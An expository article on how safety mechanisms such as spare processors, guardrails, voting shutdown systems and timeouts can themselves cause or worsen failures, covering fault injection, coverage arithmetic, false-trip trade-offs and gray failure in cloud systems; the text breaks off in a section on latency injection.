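# When Safety Mechanisms Cause the Failure: What Stress-Testing and Fault Injection Have Shown

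## Safety mechanisms, faults and fault injection

A safety mechanism is any part that engineers add to a system to detect, block, contain or recover from a failure, rather than to do the system's main work. Examples include a household fuse, the spare processor in a telephone exchange, the relay that disconnects an overloaded power line, and the health check that takes an unresponsive server out of use. Some safety mechanisms, called guardrails, inspect individual requests, outputs or actions and can block or change them, as a spam filter does with mail.

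Safety mechanisms usually work, but they can shut things off, move work from one machine to another or discard data at the wrong moment. Because the problems they guard against are rare, engineers test them by deliberately introducing faults and observing how the system and its protections respond. This is called fault injection, and it provides much of the evidence on how protections go wrong.

### Fault, error, failure

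In everyday speech, "failure", "error" and "fault" are more or less interchangeable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates them, and later work on fault injection has largely kept the distinction. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive stops being correct. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators take to be the cause.

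Suppose a cosmic ray strikes a bank's computer and flips one bit of a stored account balance. The strike is the fault and the flipped bit is the error. If the computer then prints the wrong balance on a statement, that is the failure. If a program overwrites the balance before the computer uses it, the error disappears and no failure occurs.

A fault is dormant until it produces an error. Programming mistakes in rarely used code, such as recovery code, can stay dormant for years. A hidden failure is a defect in a protection mechanism that goes unnoticed until some other disturbance exposes it.

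Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary. When one component fails, its bad output is a fault for the next component, which may then fail too. To determine what a safety mechanism did, it is useful to draw the boundary around the mechanism itself, so that a broken part, a cut cable or an overload outside it is an external fault. Even then, the cause is partly a matter of judgment. Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults, so a claim that the protection caused a failure needs to be tested.

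### A spare processor and its switch

*Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) describes how the Bell System, the American telephone company, kept its electronic exchanges running when a processor broke. The No. 2 exchange, which served towns and suburbs with 1,000 to 10,000 lines, is a simple example.

Two identical processors do the same work in step, driven by one clock. One is on-line and controls the calls, and the other stands by. A circuit called the matcher compares the data that each processor is about to write into the memory for calls in progress. Nearly all results pass through that point, so a fault in almost any part of either processor soon produces a mismatch. This probably takes no more than tens or hundreds of microseconds, during which the fault would affect only one call.

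A mismatch does not show which of the two processors is wrong, so the on-line processor runs a test program on itself while the standby is disabled. If the program finds a lasting fault, control passes to the standby, and the faulty processor is taken out of service for diagnosis and repair. As a backup, the on-line processor resets a timer at fixed intervals as long as the call-handling program cycles normally. If the call-handling program goes astray or gets stuck in a loop, the timer runs out and the exchange switches to the other processor, which starts from an initial state.

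The matcher, the test program, the timer, the switch and the spare together make up the safety mechanism. They handle faults and play no part in connecting calls, but they are also circuits and programs with faults of their own. The No. 2 exchange had only one matcher, in a maintenance unit that had no duplicate. The self-test relies on a processor that may itself be faulty. Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance a recursive concept because the protective parts need protection too, for example through copies of the circuit that compares results, or checkers that check themselves. Designers have to stop adding layers somewhere, so the outermost layer is left unprotected.

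### Four ways to be involved in a failure

A safety mechanism can itself cause a failure. If engineers set the timer in the exchange too short, it can run out on a busy evening, when the program takes longer than usual to complete its cycle. The exchange then switches processors and restarts, disconnecting callers although nothing was broken.

A safety mechanism can also amplify a small fault, responding to a real problem in a way that does more harm than the fault would have done. For example, a restart might drop hundreds of calls to clear an error that would have spoiled one. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) measured something close to this in Delta-4, a European project that built fault-tolerant computer networks. Their test network had four nodes, each with a network controller containing circuits meant to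 detect the controller's own faults and take the node off the network. The researchers injected faults into one node's controller and watched the other three nodes. In the first version tested, at least one healthy node left the network in about 15 percent of cases, and all three left in about 3.5 percent. In the last version, which had duplicated checking circuits and newer communication software, faults spread to healthy nodes in 18 of 4,019 experiments, or under half a percent. Arlat and colleagues credit the better checking circuits with most of the last improvement. However, the experiments did not test an unprotected network, which might have done worse by continuing to exchange corrupted messages.

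A mechanism that misses a fault is a separate problem. The two processors in the exchange run the same program, so if it contains a mistake, both compute the same wrong result and the matcher lets it through because it finds no difference. Duplication works against a broken component because two copies seldom break in the same way at the same time, but Avižienis and colleagues explain that protecting against a shared design mistake requires copies with separate designs. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. A mechanism can also miss a fault because its check is not running. Toy points out that the exchanges did not compare their processors during periodic diagnostics and some updates, so a fault in those periods could go undetected.

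Finally, a mechanism can hide faults until several have accumulated. A common arrangement uses three copies of a module and a voter that passes on the majority result. When one copy breaks, the other two outvote it and users notice nothing. If the fault goes undetected and a second copy breaks, there may be no majority left. Avižienis and colleagues warn that such masking conceals a loss of redundancy that may be progressive and eventually fatal, so practical designs usually add error detection. Bell's engineers did the same in their large No. 1 exchange, where the program memory corrected single-bit errors automatically but also logged each correction in a counter that the maintenance program could read.

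### The counterfactual test

A failure counts as mechanism-caused only if the safety mechanism started or amplified the damage. D₁ is the damage with the mechanism in place, and D₀ is the damage that would have occurred in the same circumstances without it. The failure is mechanism-caused if D₁ is greater than D₀. When the mechanism starts the damage, D₀ is zero. When it amplifies the damage, D₀ is positive but smaller than D₁. When it misses a fault, the two are equal, because the mechanism gave no protection but did no harm. When it hides faults, the service would have stopped at the first fault without it, so the mechanism did not cause the final failure.

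Hiding is harder to classify over a long period. Without a spare, the first fault stops the service and staff repair one part. With a spare that raises no alarm, several parts may be broken by the time anyone looks, and the repair takes longer. If that extra time outweighs the interruptions the spare prevented, the mechanism has made matters worse overall, and the case counts as amplification.

The test has two more difficulties. The first is defining "absent". Operators who trust a protection may run a system closer to its limits than they otherwise would, so removing the protection from that system gives an unfairly bad baseline. The usual response is to hold everything else fixed and state that assumption. The second is that the test applies only to a single event. A spare processor that causes one outage and prevents ten is still worth having, so a verdict of "mechanism-caused" is not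 a reason to remove it.

For past accidents, investigators estimate D₀ from records. With fault injection, they can come closer to measuring it by running the same fault twice, once with the mechanism on and once with it off. A run with the mechanism on and no fault shows any damage the mechanism causes by itself.

### False trips, missed actions, and what happens when the guard breaks

A false trip is an action that a safety mechanism takes when it should not, and a missed action is one that it should take but does not. Settings that reduce one usually increase the other. For example, a shorter timer catches a stuck program sooner but also interrupts more programs that are merely slow.

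These terms describe what the mechanism did, while the counterfactual test concerns the harm. For example, a needless switch to a healthy spare is a false trip, but it is not a failure if no call drops. A mechanism may also act when it should and still do more damage than the fault would have, because its remedy is too drastic.

A safety mechanism can itself break. If the computer that runs a spam filter crashes, the mail system can deliver everything unchecked, which is fail-open, or hold everything back, which is fail-closed. For users, failing open amounts to a missed action on every bad message, and failing closed amounts to a false trip on every legitimate one. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the qualities that can conflict, and a designer has to settle that conflict in advance when choosing between fail-open and fail-closed. Neither choice suits every system,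 since most people would want a fire door to unlock when the power goes out but a bank vault to stay locked.

### From telephone exchanges to processor simulators

Bell Laboratories began the field trial of an experimental electronic exchange in Morris, Illinois, in November 1960, according to Tsiang and Ulrich's *Automatic Trouble Diagnosis of Complex Logic Circuits* (1962). (Toy, writing much later, dates the trial to 1959.) The exchange had redundant equipment so that a single fault would not stop it, but someone still had to find and replace the broken part before its duplicate failed too. At Morris, that person had to be an ordinary telephone craftsman.

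The engineers therefore introduced over 50,000 known faults into the exchange's central control and had its diagnostic program examine each one. They recorded the test results, sorted them and printed them as a dictionary. A craftsman diagnosing a real fault could look up its pattern of results and find a short list of suspect circuit packs. For the No. 1 exchange that followed, engineers replaced each plug-in pack with a device that produced every possible single fault of that pack, one at a time, and recorded the system's reaction on magnetic tape. This time they also used the results to find and correct weaknesses in fault detection and recovery.

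Both projects injected faults into the exchange's ordinary circuits to test its fault handling. Arlat and colleagues reason that every component needs tests with the inputs it will meet in service, and for a protective mechanism those inputs are faults. An engineer can put any number of normal calls through an exchange without ever running its recovery program. In their view, fault injection both exposes defects in the protection so that engineers can remove them and yields an estimate of coverage, the probability that the mechanism detects and correctly handles a fault once one occurs.

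Arlat and colleagues did both with MESSALINE, a tool that injects faults at chip pins. On the Delta-4 network, it forced pins on 86 chips to a constant zero or one, up to three pins at a time. The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each. About 93 percent of the faults produced errors, and the results helped the developers debug several releases of the communication software.

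Pin-level tools need a finished machine and physical access to it. Kooli and Di Natale (2014), in *A Survey on Simulation-Based Fault Injection Tools for Complex Systems*, add that physical methods, such as heavy-ion radiation, may damage the equipment and make results hard to collect. Simulation avoids the risk of damage and is cheaper, but its results are only as good as the model of the system and the faults. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, recounts that physical injection became difficult or even impossible as chips grew more complex, and researchers turned to programs that imitate hardware faults by corrupting the state of the running software. FIAT (Fault Injection based Automated Testing) and FERRARI (Fault and Error Automatic Real-time Injector) are two such programs.

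Software fault injection in the narrower sense, which came later, alters a program's code to plant the kind of mistakes programmers make. Making these bugs realistic is difficult because the bugs that matter are the ones that survived testing. Natella ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems and found that up to 72 percent of the bugs planted by a leading technique were unrepresentative, because ordinary test cases consistently caught them. A protection that copes well with such bugs has been tested on easier faults than those it will face in use. Safety standards still include fault injection. Natella cites the draft automotive standard ISO 26262, which calls for error detection and handling in software and for fault injection to verify them.

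Internet companies took fault injection out of the laboratory. Google has run company-wide disaster exercises since the mid-2000s, in which staff simulate the loss of systems or whole sites. Around 2010 Netflix began running Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down live servers at random, to make its engineers build services that survive the loss of a server. Controlled experiments of this kind on live or realistic distributed systems are now called chaos engineering.

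Researchers also still inject faults into single bits. *CHAOS* (Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source fault injector for gem5, a widely used processor simulator. Despite its name, the tool belongs to the older hardware tradition. It flips bits in registers, caches and main memory, or holds them permanently at zero or one. Vinciguerra and colleagues sort the outcomes into five classes: a crash, a timeout, an error that the system detects but cannot recover from, a masked fault with no effect on the result, and silent data corruption, the plainest form of missed action, in which the output is wrong and no warning appears.

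### Four families of injected faults

The formal taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues contains 31 likely combinations of fault properties, more than anyone needs in order to plan a test. A rougher division into four families covers most of what testers inject or provoke:

- Latency: a correct answer arrives too late.
- Corruption: an answer arrives on time but is wrong, as when a bit flips or a sensor reports an object that does not exist.
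- Cascade: the failure of one part passes errors or extra load to the next, which then fails too.
- Human error: a person makes a wrong setting or takes a wrong action. Toy's example is the technician who pulls a circuit pack out of the working processor while repairing the spare.

Latency and corruption are the easiest faults to inject, because a tool can delay or alter data at a chosen point. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the data about its surroundings that a simulated self-driving car sends to its steering and braking software. They compared 8,695 ordinary crossings of an intersection with 9,661 crossings under injected faults. Delayed data, missed vehicles and phantom vehicles each raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift, another distortion, brought vehicles closer together without a statistically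 significant rise in collisions, so a test that counted only crashes would have missed its effect.

Cascades and human errors are harder to test by fault injection. A tester can remove one server under heavy load, but whether a cascade follows depends on the rest of the system at that moment, including how much spare capacity it has. Natella counts operator mistakes among the faults that testers can inject. A script can easily reproduce a wrong command, but it is much harder to reproduce what the operator would have done after seeing the alarm.

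## The arithmetic of imperfect protection

The counterfactual test judges one event at a time. Deciding whether a protection is the largest remaining source of failure in a system requires comparing two rates: how often the protection goes wrong, and how often the dangers it guards against still get through. A few lines of algebra are usually enough for this.

### A spare and the switch to it

A system runs two identical units at once, either of which can carry the service alone. Each unit fails at a rate λ (lambda) per hour. Staff repair a failed unit at a rate μ (mu) per hour, so a repair takes 1/μ hours on average. Coverage, c, is here the probability that the system detects a unit's failure, identifies which unit failed and carries on with the other. Otherwise, with probability 1−c, the service stops even though a healthy unit is available.

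The service can stop in two ways:

- Double failure: one of the two units fails, which happens at a rate of 2λ, and the other fails before the repair is complete, which has a probability of about λ/μ. The rate is about 2λ²/μ.
- Mishandled single failure: one unit fails and the system does not cope. The rate is 2λ(1−c).

Suppose each unit fails once in 10,000 hours (λ = 0.0001), a repair takes two hours (μ = 0.5) and coverage is 99 percent. Double failures then stop the service 0.04 times per million hours, while mishandled single failures stop it 2 times, or 50 times as often.

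| Coverage | Mishandled failures per million hours | Mean time to service failure | Gain over a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2,850 years | 2,500 times |
| 99.98% | 0.04 | 1,430 years | 1,250 times |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 480 years | 420 times |
| 99% | 2 | 56 years | 49 times |
| 90% | 20 | 5.7 years | 5 times |
| 50% | 100 | 1.1 years | none |

The two rates are equal when 2λ(1−c) = 2λ²/μ, which simplifies to 1−c = λ/μ. Mishandled recovery becomes the larger source of failure once the chance of mishandling a fault exceeds the chance that the second unit fails during the repair. In the example, the chance of a second failure during repair is 0.0002, so coverage has to be above 99.98 percent before double failures dominate. Better parts and faster repairs raise this threshold because they make λ/μ smaller. Halving the repair time halves only the rate of double failures, which is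 the smaller risk when coverage is below the threshold.

Sanders (2006) uses the same model in *Computer System Analysis*, a set of university course slides, and points out that losing a thousandth of coverage can cut the benefit of the second unit by a factor of ten. This holds when repair is fast relative to failure. The gain over a single unit is roughly 1/[2(λ/μ + 1−c)], so when λ/μ is 0.0001, a drop from perfect coverage to 99.9 percent reduces the gain from 5,000 to about 450. When λ/μ is 0.01, the same drop reduces it only from 50 to about 45. At 99 percent coverage, the gain can never exceed 50, however fast the repair.

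Coverage matters so much because of repair. In *Markov chain models*, Karlsson (2012) analyzes a system without repair, in which a spare that cannot fail while idle takes over once. Its mean time to failure is (1+c)/λ, where c is coverage and λ is the failure rate, so lowering coverage from 100 to 99 percent shortens that time by half a percent. A repairable pair, by contrast, survives thousands of single failures in succession and has to handle every one correctly.

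Designers can also reduce double failures by splitting each unit into parts that switch independently. Toy explains that Bell did this in its large No. 1 exchange, where six duplicated parts could form 64 working combinations. If the six parts were equally reliable, the split would cut double failures to a sixth. The total number of single faults would stay the same, but the recovery program would have more combinations to handle correctly. Bell's field records suggest that this was a real drawback, since Toy attributes more of the downtime in them to recovery than to hardware.

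Only some mishandled failures are mechanism-caused. If the on-line unit breaks and the switch does nothing, this is a missed action, because a system without a spare would have stopped too. If the standby unit breaks and the system stops or switches over to the broken unit, the spare has caused an outage that a single unit would not have had. With equal coverage for both units, half the mishandled failures are of this second kind. In the example, that is 1 per million hours, or 25 times the rate of double failures. The pair also prevents 99 outages per million hours by surviving faults in the on-line unit, so it is well worth having. Ignoring double failures, the spare causes more outages than it prevents only when coverage falls below one half, as the last row of the table shows.

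### When another spare makes things worse

Aircraft cannot repair their computers in flight, so designers add more copies. In *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, Wu analysed a flight control system of this kind and found that a group of n units, each with failure rate λ, fails during a flight of T hours with a probability of about nλT(1−c), where c is the coverage of the first failure. This approximation holds unless coverage is extremely close to perfect, and under it, adding spares increases the risk. In Wu's case study, the probability of losing control of the aircraft was about one in ten billion with perfect coverage of damage to the control surfaces, and about one in a million with 85 percent coverage.

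Wu also found that going from four interface computers to three slightly improved reliability. The formula suggests that the fourth computer's slightly better coverage did not make up for having one more computer that could fail. Test data gave a coverage of 99.2 percent for the first failure among four voting units and 99 percent among three. Four units therefore contribute 4 × 0.008 = 0.032 times λT, and three contribute 3 × 0.01 = 0.030 times λT.

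If coverage is the same for every unit, the best number of units is small. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a mission, the system needs only one working unit, and coverage is 99 percent. A system with one unit fails in 100 of every million missions, compared with about 2 for two units, 3 for three and 4 for four. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) reports the same pattern for fairly reliable components across a wide range of realistic coverage values. The best number was two units when each component had its own fixed coverage, and four when the system selected among components mainly by voting.

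Retrying after an error has a similar limit. When a computer detects an error, it can discard the affected component at once or retry in case the disturbance was brief. Retrying saves healthy components, but Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, found that it may make the system less reliable unless error detection is nearly perfect. If the fault is still present after the retry, the component may produce a second error that the detector misses, and this risk can outweigh the benefit of keeping the component.

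### Estimating coverage by fault injection

All these results depend on c, which nobody can determine from a circuit diagram. Fault injection estimates it by injecting n faults, counting how many the system handles correctly, and dividing by n.

Estimates of how well protection works depend on which faults are counted and how. In the Delta-4 experiments, Arlat and colleagues left out injected faults that produced no error, because the protection had nothing to handle in those runs. Including them would have made the protection look more effective than it was. Each experiment also had a time limit, so a fault that the system would have handled a minute later counted as unhandled, which biases the estimate downwards. Errors that vanished without being detected were harder to classify, because some other mechanism may have removed them or they may have been lying dormant. A cautious analyst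 can count them as failures.

For the best version of the network, with 18 unhandled faults out of 4,019, Arlat and colleagues estimated coverage at 99.55 percent, with 95 percent confidence limits of 99.34 and 99.70. System reliability depends on the uncovered share, which varies more than twofold within those limits, from 0.30 to 0.66 percent. On the pessimistic assumption that any fault that spreads to a healthy node brings down the network, they calculated that the network would run about 500 times as long as a single node before failing, with limits of 400 and 800. On the optimistic assumption that the network survives the loss of two nodes at once, the figure was 2,000, with limits of 800 and 4,000. The choice of assumption affected the result about as much as the sampling error did.

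A campaign in which every injected fault is handled gives only a lower bound on coverage. If the probability of mishandling a fault is q, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1−q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on q is the value that satisfies (1−q)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this is q ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A clean run of 300 tests therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that coverage is at least 99 percent.

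The duplicated system above needed 99.98 percent coverage, and demonstrating that takes 15,000 tests without a failure. At five minutes each, as in the Delta-4 experiments, the tests would take 52 days of continuous running. One unhandled fault raises the requirement to about 23,700 tests. Even if all 4,019 Delta-4 experiments had succeeded, they would have established a coverage of only about 99.93 percent. Fault injection therefore needs far more tests to establish excellent coverage than to reveal poor coverage.

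The 3/n rule accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that testers draw faults at random from those the system will meet in use, and Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling both the faults and the system's workload this way. Injecting the same fault 15,000 times would satisfy the formula but show almost nothing about how the system handles other faults. Leaving a small class of faults out of the tests can also distort the estimate. Suppose 95 percent of real faults resemble the injected ones, and the system handles 99.99 percent of those, while the other 5 percent are software faults, of which it handles 90 percent. True coverage is then about 99.5 percent, and the mishandled share is some 50 times what the tests indicate. Natella's finding that most of the bugs planted by one leading technique could be unrepresentative suggests that this is a practical problem. If testers have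 the necessary field records, they can weight each class of fault by how often it occurs in service.

### Guards in the path of every request

Unlike a spare, many guardrails sit in front of the main service, so every request has to pass through them. If such a guardrail fails closed, meaning it blocks requests when it breaks, users can get a response only when both the guardrail and the service are working.

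Suppose the guard is available 99.9 percent of the time and the service behind it 99.95 percent. If their outages are independent, both are up 0.999 × 0.9995 = 99.85 percent of the time. Over a year the guard is down for about 8.8 hours and the service for about 4.4, so the guard accounts for two thirds of roughly 13 hours of downtime. Without the guard, users would have had only the 4.4 hours. A fail-closed guard causes more downtime than the service it protects whenever its availability is lower.

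Downtime from guards also adds up. Five independent checks in a row, each available 99.9 percent of the time, together cause nearly 44 hours of downtime a year, over nine tenths of total downtime. A single guard would need to be available about 99.994 percent of the time to keep its share to a tenth.

They could run two copies of the guard and let either one handle the traffic. If the copies failed independently and the switch between them were perfect, both would be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If 3 percent of guard outages hit both copies, perhaps because both load the same faulty list of rules, the figure rises to about 16 minutes. That is still far less than 8.8 hours, but almost all of the remaining downtime comes from those shared outages.

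Failing open avoids the downtime but leaves requests unchecked for the same 8.8 hours. If the guard normally catches 95 percent of bad requests, the average share that gets through rises only from 5 percent to about 5.1 percent. This holds only if bad requests arrive at random. An attacker who can tell when the guard is down, or can crash it, will send them during those hours.

### Voting: false trips against missed actions

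Industrial plants face the trade-off between false trips and missed actions whenever they install an automatic shutdown. A common approach is to have several channels, each with its own sensor and logic, vote on whether to shut the plant down. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can trigger a shutdown, while in two-out-of-three, at least two channels have to call for it.

Standard approximations from industrial safety give the performance of each arrangement. Let u be the rate at which a channel silently loses its ability to act, and T the time between tests that would reveal the loss. The probability that a channel is dead at time t after the last test is about ut, which averages uT/2 over the interval. A one-out-of-two arrangement misses a demand only if both channels are dead. The probability of this is about (ut)², which averages (uT)²/3. A two-out-of-three arrangement misses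 a demand if any two channels are dead, and there are three such pairs, so the average is about (uT)².

For false trips, let s be the rate at which one channel trips needlessly and R the time to repair it. A two-out-of-three system trips falsely when one of its three channels trips falsely and one of the other two does the same before the first is repaired. That gives a false-trip rate of 3s × 2s × R, or 6s²R.

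| Arrangement | Average probability of a missed action | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | uT/2 | s |
| One-out-of-two | (uT)²/3 | 2s |
| Two-out-of-three | (uT)² | 6s²R |

These formulas assume that channels fail independently. A common correction uses the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of failures that affect all channels at once. Anderson, Stott and colleagues, in *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy in Human Rated Launch Vehicle Systems*, take a β of 3.09 percent from a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission database and apply it to a valve that has to open on command and fails to do so 5 percent of the time. Adding a second valve in parallel reduces the failure probability to 0.25 percent if the valves fail independently, and to 0.39 percent if common-cause failures are included.

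The next table uses β = 3 percent and yearly tests. On average, each channel fails silently once every 50 years (u = 0.02) and trips falsely once every ten years (s = 0.1). Repairs take a hundredth of a year, or nearly four days.

| Arrangement | Missed actions per 10,000 demands, independent | Same, with common cause | False trips per 1,000 years, independent | Same, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
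| One-out-of-one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One-out-of-two | 1.3 | 4.3 | 200 | 197 |
| Two-out-of-three | 4.0 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

One-out-of-two voting misses the fewest demands but produces twice as many false trips as a single channel. Two-out-of-three voting misses fewer demands than a single channel and also produces fewer false trips, which explains its popularity. Common-cause failure narrows the gap in missed demands between the two voting schemes. It also causes more than four fifths of the false trips that remain with two-out-of-three, so adding a fourth channel of the same make would prevent few of them.

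Which arrangement does less harm depends on how often the plant needs the shutdown and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the plant needs the shutdown once in ten years, one-out-of-two prevents about 25 more missed actions per million years than two-out-of-three, but causes about 193,000 more false trips. It is the better choice only if a missed action does at least 7,700 times as much harm as a false trip. That is conceivable if a missed action leads to an explosion and a false trip loses a day's production.

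Anderson and colleagues describe a case in which preventing both mistakes made a design too expensive and complex for NASA to accept. The planned fire-suppression system for the space station piped carbon dioxide to each equipment rack. NASA's rules required that no single fault should stop the gas from reaching a fire, which meant two valves in parallel. Because the gas could also suffocate the crew, the rules required that no single fault should release it by accident, which meant adding valves in series, for a total of four per rack. In the paper's simplified valve example, the same step from two valves to four raises the probability that the valves fail to open a path for the gas from 0.25 to 0.95 percent. NASA rejected the four-valve design and chose a portable extinguisher that a crew member connects to a port in the rack.

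A single β is a crude summary of everything the channels share, especially when the channels are computers. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Embedded Digital System Reliability and Safety Analyses* (2001), Kaufman and Johnson found that existing definitions of common-cause failure treated hardware and software as independent, although they carry out each function together in a working system.

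### Rare targets and the balance of harm

Unlike a plant shutdown, which responds to a condition that persists, a guardrail that judges individual requests has the added difficulty that nearly all of them are legitimate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is bad, and the guardrail detects 95 percent of bad requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of good ones. Of a million requests, 100 are bad, and the guardrail blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 good ones, so about 98 percent of its blocks are wrong.

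Better detection barely changes this. A guard that caught all 100 bad requests would still be wrong in 98 percent of its blocks. For even half of the blocks to be right, the false-trip rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, which is about the same as the share of bad requests.

Requiring two guards to agree before blocking a request spares more good requests if the guards make different mistakes. With the same figures for each guard and fully independent errors, the pair would block about 90 bad requests and 25 good ones. If 3 percent of each guard's false trips come from a shared cause, such as the same misleading keyword, the pair blocks about 170 good requests, and most blocks are wrong again, roughly two thirds of them.

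A guard that is wrong 98 percent of the time may still be worth having. Let p be the share of bad requests, d the detection rate and f the false-trip rate. Let H be the harm averted by stopping one bad request, and L the loss from blocking one good request. The guard does more good than harm when

p × d × H > (1−p) × f × L.

With the figures above, H has to be at least 53 times L. A mail filter easily meets this threshold if it stops a fraud that costs thousands of dollars and its mistakes only send an occasional newsletter to a folder where the reader can find it. A filter that blocks advertising but silently deletes job offers falls short. H should include only harm that the guard actually prevents, so it is smaller if the sender can rephrase a blocked request and try again.

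Outages also count against the guard. If it fails closed and is down 0.1 percent of the time, it rejects a further 0.1 percent of good requests, and the required ratio rises from 53 to about 63. Any delay or running cost the guard adds to every request also goes on the right-hand side.

A guard can meet the condition as a whole and still be too strict. Suppose its operators tighten the setting, which raises detection from 95 to 96 percent and doubles false trips to 1 percent. In a million requests, the guard then stops one more bad request and blocks about 5,000 more good ones. If H is 200 times L, the guard still does more good than harm, but its net benefit is smaller than before the change.

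## Latency: protections that mistake slowness for failure, or cause it

A timeout is a limit on how long a program waits for a reply before it treats the other side as failed. The timer in Bell's telephone exchange was one, and large computer systems now contain thousands. In a heartbeat scheme, each machine sends a short message to a monitor every few seconds, and the monitor marks the machine as dead after a set number of messages fail to arrive. In a health check, the monitor sends the machine a request and waits for a reply. If a machine's heartbeats or replies don't arrive, the system usually stops sending it work, and often restarts or replaces it.

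When a monitor's timer runs out without a message, the monitor cannot distinguish between a crashed machine, a busy one, and a network that lost or delayed the message. Waiting longer reduces the uncertainty but never eliminates it, because an ordinary network sets no upper limit on how late a message can be.

### From one late reply to a shrinking pool

Suppose ten servers share a service's traffic and each is busy 80 percent of the time. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time is the time a request takes on an idle server divided by the fraction of time the server is idle. Here that fraction is 0.2, so the average response takes five times as long as it would on an idle server.

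One server now pauses briefly and misses its heartbeats, so the monitor removes it from the pool. The other nine take over its traffic, which makes them 89 percent busy and raises the response time to nine times that of an idle server. If the slower replies cause a second server to miss its heartbeats, the remaining eight are busy all the time and their queues grow without limit. More heartbeats arrive late, and the monitor removes more servers. All ten servers were healthy throughout, and without the monitor the only damage would have been one brief pause.

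Whether the first false trip matters depends on spare capacity. If the servers had been 40 percent busy, losing one would have raised the response time only from 1.7 to 1.8 times its idle value. Retries can keep such an overload going after its trigger is gone, which is called metastable failure.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case from the storage service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One data server was running short of capacity, but because of a reporting bug, the program that assigns writes to servers did not detect this and kept sending it writes. The server crashed, rebooted and received more writes. After several rounds, a failure detector classified the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. Its removal, together with a flaw in how data was copied, put more pressure on the healthy servers, some of which then failed in the same way, until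 the failure cascaded through the system. The detector had correctly registered the repeated crashes, but removing the server did more harm because the underlying fault was a shortage of capacity.

### Machines that are slow but not dead

The opposite mistake is to leave a badly slowed machine in service. "Limplock", a term from 2013, describes a system that runs extremely slowly because of one degraded part and fails to switch to available healthy parts. *Towards Reliable Cloud Systems* (Do, 2014) reports experiments on five widely used open-source systems. The researchers slowed a machine's network card or disk by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, and crashed machines for comparison. Of the 22 protocols they tested, which are procedures such as reading a file or re-creating a lost copy, 15 could enter limplock.

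The most striking result came from Hadoop, which splits large computations among many machines. A 30-machine cluster with one slow network card went from 172 finished jobs an hour to about one in a little over four hours. Two protections should have prevented this:

- Hadoop's file system, HDFS, sends data in packets of 64 kilobytes and gives up on a machine only if no response to a packet arrives for 60 seconds. A transfer can therefore slow to about one kilobyte per second, less than a ten-thousandth of the normal speed, without triggering a switch to another machine.
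- Hadoop starts a backup copy of any task that lags far behind the others in its job. When every task in a job needed data from the machine with the slow card, all of them slowed together and none lagged.

The stuck tasks occupied healthy machines until new jobs had nowhere to run. Under the counterfactual test, these are missed actions, because the cluster would have been just as slow without either protection. Suminto, Stuardo and colleagues (2017) later reported the same kind of collapse and concluded that a machine with a degraded network connection is worse than a dead one.

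A single slow machine affects a large share of users. If a cluster has n machines and one is slow, the probability that at least one of r reads goes to it is 1−((n−1)/n)ʳ. HDFS normally sends each write through three machines, so the probability for r writes is 1−((n−3)/n)ʳ. With 30 machines, a user who makes ten reads has a 29 percent chance of using the slow machine, and one who makes ten writes has a 65 percent chance.

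Huang and colleagues use the same arithmetic for network switches. The network routes traffic around a switch that stops completely, but it usually keeps sending traffic through one that silently drops a few packets. A web request that fans out to 20 back-end servers across four switches has a 99.7 percent chance of using any particular switch, so one faulty switch delays nearly every request. Adding switches then makes the problem worse, because each new switch can fail in the same way.

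Huang and colleagues say a system is in gray failure when it appears unhealthy to at least one application that uses it but healthy to its own monitor. This can happen when a program still sends heartbeats but the part that handles requests is stuck. In another Azure case, virtual machines had lost most of their network connection, but their heartbeats reached the monitor by a different route, through software on the host computer, so recovery did not start until users complained. The researchers recommend measuring several signs of health and sending probes along the paths that applications use, though they warn that too many probes can burden a system that is already struggling. They say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on experience at Azure and give no count.

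In *Fail-Slow at Scale* (2018), Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues collected 101 reports of slow hardware from 12 institutions, including disks, memory, processors and network equipment. Staff found the cause within minutes in only 1 percent of cases. In 17 percent it took months, and in 45 percent the time was unknown. In one report, a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks.

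Some of the slowness came from protections inside the hardware. Memory that corrects its own errors and drivers that resend lost packets add little delay when errors are rare, but as a part wears out, this hidden repair work can take up most of its time. In several cases, networks lost between 1 and 50 percent of their packets, and resending them cut throughput by orders of magnitude.

The reports are anecdotes that engineers remembered because the incidents were severe, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. For a rough idea of frequency, Luu's *Slowlock* cites a survey of about 3,000 failures in four distributed systems. Of the 424 hardware failures in the survey, 14 (about 3 percent) involved degraded, or slow, hardware.

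### Injecting delay

When Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down a machine, the machine closes its connections and stops answering, and timeouts handle this well. Latency injection instead keeps the machine running but slows it, for example by limiting its network card to a hundredth of its normal speed.

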